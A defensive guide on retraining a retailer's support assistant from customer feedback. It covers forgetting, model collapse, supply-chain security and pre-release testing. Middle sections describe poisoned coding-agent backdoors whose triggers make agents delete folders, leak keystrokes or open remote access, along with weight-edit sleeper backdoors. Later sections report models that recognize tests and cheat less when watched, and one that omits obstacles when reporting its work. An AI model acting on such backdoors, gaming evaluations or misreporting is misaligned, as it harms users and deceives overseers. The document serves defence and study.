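Training on one month's conversations can also damage skills that those conversations rarely require. For example, if most of December's conversations are about late parcels, training on them might make the assistant worse at handling warranty claims.

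In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights on one kind of task and tested them on others. Imitation caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning, even when the model imitated only its own correct answers. Cutting the learning rate to one-tenth reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well, even after more passes over the data.

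To explain the difference, the researchers built a simplified mathematical model in which one bell curve represents an old skill and another a new one. When the model could form two curves, imitation gained 0.9 of the possible overlap with the new skill and lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old one. Reinforcement learning made the same gain and left the old skill largely intact. But when the model could form only one curve, reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old skill than imitation did, 0.70 compared with 0.64. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve case closer to real language models, which already have many skills.

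Reinforcement learning protected older skills mainly because it trained on fresh answers from the current model. With imitation, the model also forgot much less when it wrote new training answers at the start of each pass. The retailer's approved replies all come from last month's model, so training on them loses this advantage once the weights change.

### Narrowing from a model's own outputs

The retailer's assistant wrote the replies in its training data, so each updated model trains partly on the previous model's output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the danger with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die have about a 16% chance of never showing a 2, and a new die made to match such rolls could never show one. Similarly, a model that trains on its own outputs can lose rare answers, which researchers call model collapse.

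Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, describe when this happens in a simplified model based on bell curves. If each round of training uses only the latest outputs, variety eventually shrinks to nothing. If each round keeps the original data and all later outputs, variety levels off at a fraction of its original amount:

fraction kept = sin(π/√*n*) ÷ (π/√*n*)

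Here *n* is the number of examples added per round. The fraction is 99.2% with 200 examples and 84% with ten. Keeping old data therefore almost prevents the problem.

Selecting the outputs closest to a preferred target for training brings model collapse back, even if the company keeps all the old data. The retailer does something similar when it trains its model to imitate only replies with a thumbs-up. If customers reliably approve a warm apology followed by a voucher, later versions may respond that way in cases that need a technical answer. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists increasingly templated replies and early losses on rare subjects among the symptoms of collapse.

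Real systems may degrade less than these simplified models. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work arguing that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions. The retailer also gets new messages from real customers every month, so only the replies are model output fed back into training. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) notes earlier evidence that even a small reserve of real data can stabilize training. The retailer could use replies written by its support staff as that reserve.

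### Waiting for the outcome

The most direct remedy for misleading ratings is to check later whether the answer worked. The retailer could track whether the customer contacts it again about the same order within a week. If customers approve 16,000 of the 20,000 rated replies and 10% of those customers contact it again about the same order, the retailer would need to review 1,600 approved replies before training.

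This signal also exists for the 980,000 conversations that nobody rated, so the retailer would depend less on the few people who press the buttons. A one-week wait fits easily into a monthly update, although conversations from the week before each update would have to go into the next one.

Repeat contacts can also be misleading. A customer who gives up looks the same as one whose problem is solved, and a customer may make contact again because a courier lost the parcel, even though the assistant's answer was correct. An assistant trained only to prevent repeat contacts might also learn to discourage people from asking for help. The retailer should combine this signal with its own records, such as whether it paid the refund. Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes instead of waiting for them, which is faster but depends on the quality of the simulation.

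### Limiting what an update can change

The retailer could protect older skills by reserving 10,000 of its 50,000 places for earlier conversations and staff-written examples, with extra places for rare subjects. Staff-written examples are better where they exist, because reusing customers' conversations gives the model more chances to memorize them.

It can also penalize an update for drifting from the previous model. In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty changes the reward for each reply to:

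reward − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model)

With β at 0.05, a reply that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.12 points. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the new model's replies, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two models are. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that this distance, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. But Chen and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning usually forgot about as little without the penalty, so fresh data may matter more. Han and colleagues used such a penalty and still got a chatbot that said "bye" too often. Small changes can also add up over many months, so the retailer should compare each update with a fixed, trusted version as well as with last month's.

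*DataShield* (2026) describes several ways to protect a model's refusals, including freezing the weights most important to safety, repairing the model after fine-tuning, adding safety examples and removing training examples that weaken refusals. Adding safety examples is the easiest to try. The retailer's set should include requests its own assistant must refuse, such as changing the delivery address on someone else's account.

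A separate safety reward can favor refusals even when customers dislike them. Han and colleagues trained one on experts' judgments and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and hearts, but safety still fell somewhat. When a company adds rewards together, a high score for pleasing the user can offset a low score for safety. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. The retailer could apply the same rule to safety and accuracy, so that a thumbs-up adds no reward if the assistant skipped an identity check or promised a refund that the order system never issued.

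## Protecting datasets, model files and training systems

Screening ratings and choosing rewards carefully help only if nobody tampers with the data or the model afterwards. An intruder, employee or supplier can often do more damage than a customer, because they may be able to rewrite the assistant's replies in the training data or replace the model.

### What someone could alter

| Part of the pipeline | What a change could do | Main control |
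|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Add invented conversations or remove complaints | Storage that nobody can overwrite, with a fingerprint of each day's log |
| Labels and ratings | Turn a rejected refund into an approved one | A record of who changed each label, and second labels for risky subjects |
| Base model | Bring in a backdoor before the retailer trains anything | A fixed version that matches the developer's published fingerprint |
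| Training code and packages | Alter data during training or steal passwords | Review by a second person, and packages from an internal store |
| Reward or judge model | Score bad replies highly in every later update | The same protection as the assistant, and tests on replies that staff have labeled |
| Checkpoint | Replace the trained model with another | A signature as soon as training ends |
| File in use | Give customers a model that nobody tested | A signature check every time a server loads it |

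Protecting the model file in use is not enough, because other software controls which model receives each message. Microsoft (2026) analyzed an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to its model providers. Such a gateway may hold access keys, database credentials and routing settings. An intruder who can edit the routing settings could send customers' messages to a different model without changing the signed file, so the retailer should protect those settings as carefully as the weights.

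### Fingerprints and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size. Changing one letter in one conversation produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

A fingerprint stored next to the file offers little protection, since an intruder who replaces the file can replace the fingerprint too. A digital signature solves this with a pair of linked keys. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the public key but can't use that key to create a new signature. The retailer could use these keys for a monthly update as follows.

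1. **Fingerprint the dataset.** After selection, redaction and labeling, the retailer computes a hash of each of the 50,000 conversations together with its label, then a hash of the whole list.
2. **Record the inputs.** A short file, the manifest, lists the dataset's hash, the base model's hash, the exact version of the training code and its packages, and the training settings.
3. **Check them before training.** The training system recomputes the hashes and stops if any of them differ from the manifest.
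4. **Sign the checkpoint.** When training ends, the system adds the new checkpoint's hash to the manifest. A separate signing service signs the manifest, and the private key never leaves that service.
5. **Verify before loading.** The server that runs the assistant checks the signature, recomputes the hash of the file it is about to load, and confirms that this is the version approved for release. If any check fails, it keeps running the current version.

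An old checkpoint keeps its valid signature, so without the approval check an intruder could restore a version that the retailer had withdrawn for leaking addresses.

If the retailer hashes each conversation separately, it can later work out which updates used a particular conversation. But hashing doesn't make the text anonymous. Someone who knows everything in a short message except the phone number can try possible numbers until the hash matches. Mixing a secret value into each hash prevents this.

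Few third-party models come with such records. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Hugging Face supports model signing, but adoption is limited and platforms share no standard way to check a model's integrity.

### What a signature cannot show

A signature shows that a file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the file was clean when it was signed. If 200 hostile ratings pass the retailer's screening, the retailer will sign them along with the honest ones.

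Attackers can also obtain genuine signatures. In June 2026 a self-spreading program called Miasma poisoned 32 software packages published under a Red Hat name. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* explains that the attackers had taken over the automated publishing system's credentials, so the malicious packages carried signatures meant to confirm integrity.

The retailer can't easily confirm a manifest by repeating the training, either. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so two runs on the same data usually give slightly different weights and therefore completely different hashes. The retailer has to rely on the training system to record accurately which data produced which checkpoint. An intruder who controls that system can write a false record and have it signed.

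### The counterfeit Privacy Filter

A redaction filter is a model from an outside supplier, and it runs on conversations that still contain names and addresses. On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied the original model card almost word for word and added a file, loader.py, which downloaded and ran a program that stole passwords and other credentials from Windows computers.

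The counterfeit repository was among Hugging Face's top trending projects until the site removed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believed the attackers had inflated these numbers, so we don't know how many people ran the program. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it on Windows to treat the computer as compromised.

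This attack did not depend on the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from harmful behavior trained into the weights. Malicious code is easier to guard against. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file, while the newer SafeTensors format avoids this. SafeTensors would not have stopped loader.py, which was a separate script, and does not prevent backdoors in the weights.

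infosecge's *Fake OpenAI Model on HuggingFace Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, a post on a security architect's blog, recommends tying each download to an exact hash and letting production systems load models only from an internal store of approved copies. The retailer would need to get the hash from OpenAI itself, because a hash taken from the counterfeit page would match the counterfeit file.

### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

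Backdoors become more dangerous when a model can take actions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study published on November 12, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents (assistants that edit files and run commands) execute an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), published the same month and involving three of the same researchers, reports an experiment that measured such an attack in detail.

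In this experiment, the attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it and waits for people to download it. Syros and colleagues used two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, and about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks. They made poisoned versions of some tasks by inserting a keyword into something the agent reads, such as a file, and adding a harmful command to the agent's next reply. One command deleted the user's working folder, another leaked every command the user typed, and a third let the attacker connect to the computer. For each poisoned example, they included a clean version without the keyword, so the model would learn to issue the harmful command only when the keyword appeared.

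This training made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have put users off. The researchers therefore added a short round of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 ordinary tasks.

The researchers tested the backdoor on five public code projects that were not in the training data. With 1,200 poisoned examples, the harmful command ran successfully in 84% to 95% of trials before the reinforcement learning, depending on the model and the command. With 600 examples, it ran in 33% to 63%. They tested only one command with 240 or fewer examples, and it never ran on these projects, although it sometimes ran on tasks like those in training. The command ever ran without the keyword in only one of the 12 main combinations of model, command and number of poisoned examples.

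The poisoned examples had to include written reasoning in which the model noticed the keyword and decided to act. Without that reasoning, the success rate of the command that leaked users' typing fell from 95% to 1% in the smaller model and from 84% to 0% in the larger one. A company that reads its agent's reasoning might therefore notice this backdoor, but Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

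Reinforcement learning restored more of the smaller model's performance than the larger one's. On a test of computer terminal tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning, then rose to 35.6% after reinforcement learning. The larger model's score fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%, partly because it often ran out of time. The backdoor survived in both models, with final success rates of 96% and 84%, respectively.

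The training examples were made with Claude Code, but the backdoor also worked in other coding programs. Its success rates were 74% and 77% in Pi, and 37% and 63% in Codex, which formats commands differently. The researchers then built a version that would act only if the agent had a certain tool specific to Claude Code. It succeeded in 63% and 95% of trials when the tool was available, and never when they removed the tool or ran the model in Pi. A company that tests a downloaded model outside the software in which it will run could miss such a backdoor.

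In the most effective version of the attack, poisoned examples made up a quarter of the final training data. A supplier or an engineer could add that much, but an ordinary customer could not. Other agents may need less poisoned data; *Malice in Agentland* reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made web-browsing and tool-using agents leak confidential user information with over 80% success. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads while a company records the agent's actions for training.

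Syros and colleagues recommend tracking where models come from, screening their behavior, testing them in the software that will run them, limiting the tools they can use, and running the models in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. They did not measure how well these defenses work. For the retailer, limiting tools is probably the most useful. For example, the order system can reject refunds above a set amount, or for orders that don't belong to the signed-in customer, even if a backdoored assistant requests them.

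### Edits to a few weights

Someone who can change a stored checkpoint can add a backdoor without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack called Lazarus that edits fewer than ten neurons, small units of the model that each respond to certain patterns. The researchers chose rarely active neurons and altered them to detect a trigger and make the model output an attacker's command. The trigger could be a date, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft has not seen anyone use this method in a real attack.

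Advanced AI agents could find these edits to the model's weights when the researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while these edits make large changes in a few places. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its stated base model before deployment and after each update.

This comparison is simple for the retailer because it trains an adapter, so the hash of the base model's weights should still match the developer's. Only the much smaller adapter needs closer inspection. If the retailer merges the two into one file to make the assistant faster, it should repeat the merge on a separate machine and check that the results match.

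### Outside training platforms and labeling firms

Some companies send their preference data to an outside platform that trains the model for them. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) tests what a dishonest platform could do to a company that wants its model to produce less hate speech. The platform uses a classifier to find preference pairs about subjects such as race, gender and religion, then swaps the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs and leaves the rest unchanged.

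Swapping every selected pair reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 63.4% for a reward model based on GPT-2, and from 65.7% to 59.1% for one based on DistilBERT, another small model. When the platform swapped only a quarter of the selected pairs, accuracy fell by one or two points, which a company could easily mistake for chance variation. The company's own copy of the dataset never changes, so its hash still matches. The company would be more likely to notice the swaps if it tested the finished reward model on pairs it never sent to the platform and scored each subject separately.

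People who label data could do the same by hand. Suppose an outside firm compares 10,000 pairs of replies for the retailer, and one of its workers deliberately mislabels all 50 pairs about a certain kettle. Overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point, and a random check of 200 pairs would include, on average, only one mislabelled pair. The retailer should instead have a second firm label every pair about refunds, identity checks and rarely sold products. It should also assign the work at random, so that nobody can choose their subjects, and mix in pairs that its own staff have already judged.

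Before hiring a labeling firm, the retailer should ask whether subcontractors will do the work, whether workers can copy or download the conversations, and how soon the firm will report a breach. The retailer should send only redacted conversations and require the firm to delete them when the work ends.

### Who can change what

Separation of duties means nobody can complete a risky change alone. At the retailer, one engineer could assemble the dataset and another approve it. The signing service would sign a checkpoint only after someone other than the person who started the training run had accepted it. A team of three engineers can't give every step to a different person, but it can still stop whoever trains an update from approving its release. These rules don't help if two people collude, or if the second person approves changes without reviewing them.

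Access logs record who read, changed or exported each dataset and checkpoint, and who used the signing key. The retailer should keep them on a separate system where the training engineers can't edit them. Alerts are worth investigating if they show that someone copied thousands of conversations, changed labels after labeling had finished, or used the signing key when no training run had ended. Logs mainly help investigators find the cause of an incident afterwards, and can lead them to the wrong person if an attacker has stolen an employee's account.

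### Isolated training systems

A training system rarely needs open access to the internet. The retailer can copy approved packages and models into an internal store, let the training system read only from that store, and block all other outgoing connections. Finished checkpoints then leave by a single route that records each transfer.

In November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that these versions stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's automation service whenever Python started. An internal package store that holds back new versions for a week or two gives others time to discover such problems. If a malicious version still gets in, a training system that can't contact outside servers can't send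 the credentials out directly.

Managed cloud services need similar care. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* demonstrated attacks that poisoned models on Azure ML and Amazon SageMaker to run code there. The retailer should give each training run its own temporary credentials that let it read that month's dataset and write one checkpoint, but not change older checkpoints.

Isolating the training system can't prevent every leak, because the trained model eventually has to leave that system. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes malicious code, supplied with a model, that looks for secrets such as passwords during fine-tuning and trains the model to reveal them when the attacker enters a trigger. The secrets leave inside the checkpoint, so the retailer still has to redact its data and review any code that comes with a model.

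### Official guidance and law

*AI Data Security*, published on May 22, 2025, is joint guidance from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the NSA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists the guidance's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, meaning gradual changes in the data a system receives. The guidance comes closest to a checklist for the retailer. It recommends signing the original data, having anyone who later changes the data sign the new version, and keeping a provenance record that people can add to but not alter. The signing recommendations also cover data used in fine-tuning and training on human feedback.

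NIST's taxonomy of attacks describes defenses against poisoned data and poisoned models, but it doesn't set out a full procedure for updating a model. It is more useful for deciding which threats to test.

| | Joint guidance | NIST's taxonomy | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Poisoning | Recommends controls on data sources and changes | Classifies attacks and defenses | Requires measures against poisoned data and pretrained components, where appropriate |
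| Provenance | Recommends signatures and a permanent record | Suggests checking downloads against published hashes | Names no specific technique |
| Harm without an attacker | Covers data drift | Mostly outside its scope | Requires providers to address feedback loops |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the three that is law. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If such a system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. A model that trains on its own approved replies continues to learn in this sense, but it is less clear whether a model does if its monthly updates are trained separately and tested before release.

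These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An assistant that only tracks parcels and explains returns would probably not be high-risk, but Article 15 would probably apply if the retailer also used it to decide which customers may buy on credit.

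## Testing an update before release

A checkpoint can have a valid signature and still be worse than the version customers already use, so the retailer has to test each candidate before release. It should run the same tests on the current version, because a candidate's score of 87% means little without a baseline.

Answer quality is only one thing to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports tests of a routine update to two models, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals), prompt injection, health questions, false statements and conversations that users had flagged. The retailer could start with five tests.

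| Test | What both versions face | What blocks the release | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 3,000 recent conversations | A lower score overall, or a drop of over 5 points on any main subject | Head of customer support |
| Refusals and safety | Requests the assistant must refuse, such as changing the address on someone else's account | Any new failure | Security lead |
| Known attacks | Every jailbreak and prompt injection that has worked before | Success of an attack that the current version resists | Security lead |
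| Leakage | Attempts to extract planted strings | Recovery of a string planted in only one or two conversations | Privacy officer |
| Subjects with unusual feedback | Ordinary questions about products or policies whose ratings changed sharply | A new claim that the retailer's documents don't support | Head of product safety |

Any one of these people should be able to block a release, and none should be responsible for getting it out on time. The retailer should also set the thresholds before training begins, because a team that has spent a month on an update can easily find reasons to excuse one bad result, much as OpenAI set aside its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

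Fixed thresholds don't help if the team keeps trying new candidates on the same test. If each of 20 candidates is no better than the current version but has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The retailer should use one set of questions to choose a candidate, then test that candidate once on a different set.

### Building a fair comparison

The retailer can replay old conversations to compare the two versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a test on 54,218 past internal coding tasks. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had the new model and its predecessor each write that turn. Another model simulated the responses of any software they used. A monitor flagged 34 of the new model's turns for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 of the old model's. The retailer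 would also need a simulated order system, so that a test can't issue a real refund.

The retailer's choice of test cases can favor the candidate. Suppose it collects 100 attacks that succeeded against the current version. That version fails every test by definition, so a candidate that is no more secure will look better if it responds even slightly differently. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak test, where older models score badly partly because the prompts were designed to beat them. Half the prompts in that test came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which helps to show whether the model resists attacks beyond those it was trained on.

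The retailer should also test the model without its filters, because an attacker may get past them and a company may turn them off for trusted customers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant with its biology filters off refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests. With the filters on, the new model still refused all of them, so testing only the finished product would have missed the change. OpenAI then supplied a corrected variant that refused every request with the filters off.

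### Losses that an average hides

A candidate update can score higher overall and still fail at something the current version does well. Suppose both versions answer 1,000 questions, 100 of them about refunds.

| Questions | Current version correct | Candidate correct | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds (100) | 90 | 70 | 24 | 4 |
| Everything else (900) | 760 | 800 | 26 | 66 |
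| All (1,000) | 850 | 870 | 50 | 70 |

The candidate gains two points overall, from 85% to 87%, but drops 20 points on refunds. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. If the two versions were equally good on refunds, each of the 28 changed answers would be as likely to get better as worse, and 24 or more would get worse in about one in 11,000 comparisons. On the same assumption for the whole test, 70 or more of the 120 changed answers would get better in about 4% of comparisons.

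Researchers call an answer that changes from right to wrong a negative flip, but they measure the rate differently. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of flips by the total number of questions, which gives 5% in this example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 5.9%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds another measure, the share of the new model's errors that are flips. Here, that is 50 of 130 errors, or 38%.

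In real updates, the share of correct answers that become wrong can be much higher. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the score on a broad multiple-choice test rose by 2.1 points, but the new model missed 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly. Some of those 365 were probably lucky guesses that the new model didn't repeat, since the old model got only 41.5% of the test right. On school math problems, which the old model usually solved, the rate was 2.6%.

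The retailer's rate should be closer to the lower figure, because its assistant answers most questions correctly and each update starts from the same base model. However, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more flips when the old and new models performed about equally well, with rates above 60% in some updates. A monthly update that barely changes the average score could therefore change many individual answers.

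Results also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged how well search results matched a query. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused a 6.7% regression with one prompt, while another prompt produced much higher regression rates for nearly all model families. Going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments, so returning to an older version can also introduce errors. The retailer should test with the exact prompt its assistant will use, and run the current version twice to see how many answers change by chance.

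Security can get worse in the same way. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an attack the old model resisted may succeed against the new one. The retailer should therefore record the result of each attack separately. In OpenAI's replay test, serious flags fell by about half, but the new model more often searched for passwords and other credentials. According to OpenAI's summary, which Mowshowitz relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting its work. With a similar fault, the retailer's model might not tell a customer that her refund request had failed.

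### Reducing reversals

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists several ways to reduce negative flips. One is distillation, in which the new model trains partly on the old model's token probabilities. Other methods combine several models, constrain training to a maximum flip rate, or keep both versions running and choose between their answers.

*MUSCLE* trains an extra adapter to keep a new model compatible with the old one. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it reduced the flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% while keeping most of the performance gains. The method worked best when the two versions performed similarly, as the retailer's versions usually would.

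Running both versions looks less promising. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, using signs such as low confidence in the new model's answer. At best, low confidence caught 40% of the flips, but the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. Only one of the three cases they examined showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a small set of coding problems. The best warning sign also varied between tasks and updates, and they picked it after seeing the results. The retailer would do better to add the lost refund questions to its training examples, retrain, and test the result on fresh refund questions.

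### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

If a failure happens in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the retailer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

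| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Even if an update passes 30,000 tests without a failure, the assistant could still give up to 100 customers a month someone else's address. If one test fails, the retailer needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same limit. Meituan's set of 559 simulated cases can find common faults, but if none of the cases shows a particular kind of failure, that rules out only rates above about 0.5%, or 5,400 of the retailer's conversations a month.

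The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real traffic. The retailer learns much less from 30,000 rewordings of the same 300 questions than from 30,000 separate conversations. It can draw these conversations from the 950,000 it didn't use for training.

It also assumes that the retailer notices every failure. If a judge model misses one failure in five, 30,000 apparently clean tests rule out only rates above 1 in 8,000. For failures that software can check, such as a refund larger than the order, the retailer should use software instead of a judge model.

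### Why random tests miss backdoors

The 3 ÷ *n* rule covers failures in ordinary traffic, but a backdoor activates only when the input contains its trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one conversation in 10 million, a test of 30,000 randomly chosen conversations has a 0.3% chance of including it. If the attacker made the phrase up, no ordinary conversation will contain it. In either case, the attacker can use the phrase as often as they like.

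The retailer can improve its chances of finding a backdoor by searching the training data for possible triggers. Suppose it finds 500 unusual phrases that recur in rated conversations from different accounts. It could add each phrase to 20 ordinary requests for refunds or account changes, for a total of 10,000 tests, and run the same requests without the phrases to see whether the answers change. This would not work for a backdoor in the base model, since the retailer doesn't have that model's training data.

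### Scanning a model for backdoors

Some methods look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has the model write text without a prompt, on the theory that a poisoned model has memorized its trigger and will sometimes write it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

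Those 41 backdoors each produced a fixed output, and the models had at most 14 billion weights. The scanner was also tested on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. It found a working trigger in most but not all of them. If a backdoor made the retailer's assistant grant refunds, the wording of the assistant's replies would also vary.

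The scanner may also fail when the trigger isn't a set phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on hidden backdoors, tests a scanner under similarly narrow conditions. The poisoned models used random sentences as both triggers and target outputs. Success on these models would be little evidence that the scanner can detect a backdoor that is triggered by a topic or changes a decision.

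Another approach examines how fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares these changes with those in clean models. At first the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged no clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

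The method suits the retailer, whose adapter contains all the changes from fine-tuning, but most of the tests used small models, and the threshold for Qwen depended on a single clean model held back for testing. The retailer would also need clean adapters for comparison, and last month's adapter may contain the same backdoor. The method detects backdoors more easily than it identifies their triggers.

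Other detectors work only when someone uses the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and an attacker's could look different. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for spikes of activity inside an adapter and rejects the prompts that cause them. These detectors have to run on live traffic, where even a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt 10,000 of the retailer's conversations a month.

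### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, because its prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. Further training on ordinary tasks may not remove it either, since the backdoors in Syros and colleagues' coding agents survived reinforcement learning.

A more specialized method, targeted latent adversarial training, doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke harmful behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, but warns that it may not work on others. The retailer should not release a candidate it suspects of having a backdoor just because the candidate has had more safety training.

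### Test questions in the training data

Test questions can enter the training data through the retailer's own logs. For example, an employee might try a test question on the live assistant and rate the answer, which guarantees that the conversation will be used to train the next update. The model could then do well on that question by memorizing the answer.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 test questions enter the training data. If the updated model gets 98% of those right and 85% of the rest, its score is 87.6%. The current version scores 85%, so the retailer would measure a gain of 2.6 points even though customers would see no improvement.

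To prevent this, the retailer should exclude staff accounts from training and search the 50,000 selected conversations for close matches to its test questions. It should also replace part of the test every month with conversations that took place after it selected the training data. If the candidate does much better on old questions than on equally hard new ones, it has probably memorized some of the old ones.

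### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. OpenAI says it can treat results in which the model reasons about how it will be graded much like results on questions the model saw in training. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

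Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card doesn't show how much this changed the model's behavior. peralice (2026) offers tentative evidence of an effect on behavior in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, from one test that invited cheating. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark reduced its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1.

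The retailer's model is probably much smaller and less likely to detect that it is being tested. Replayed real conversations also give it fewer clues than invented ones would. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases. This is well below Apollo's figures, although the two tests used different tasks and settings.

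## Releasing, monitoring, reversing and patching updates

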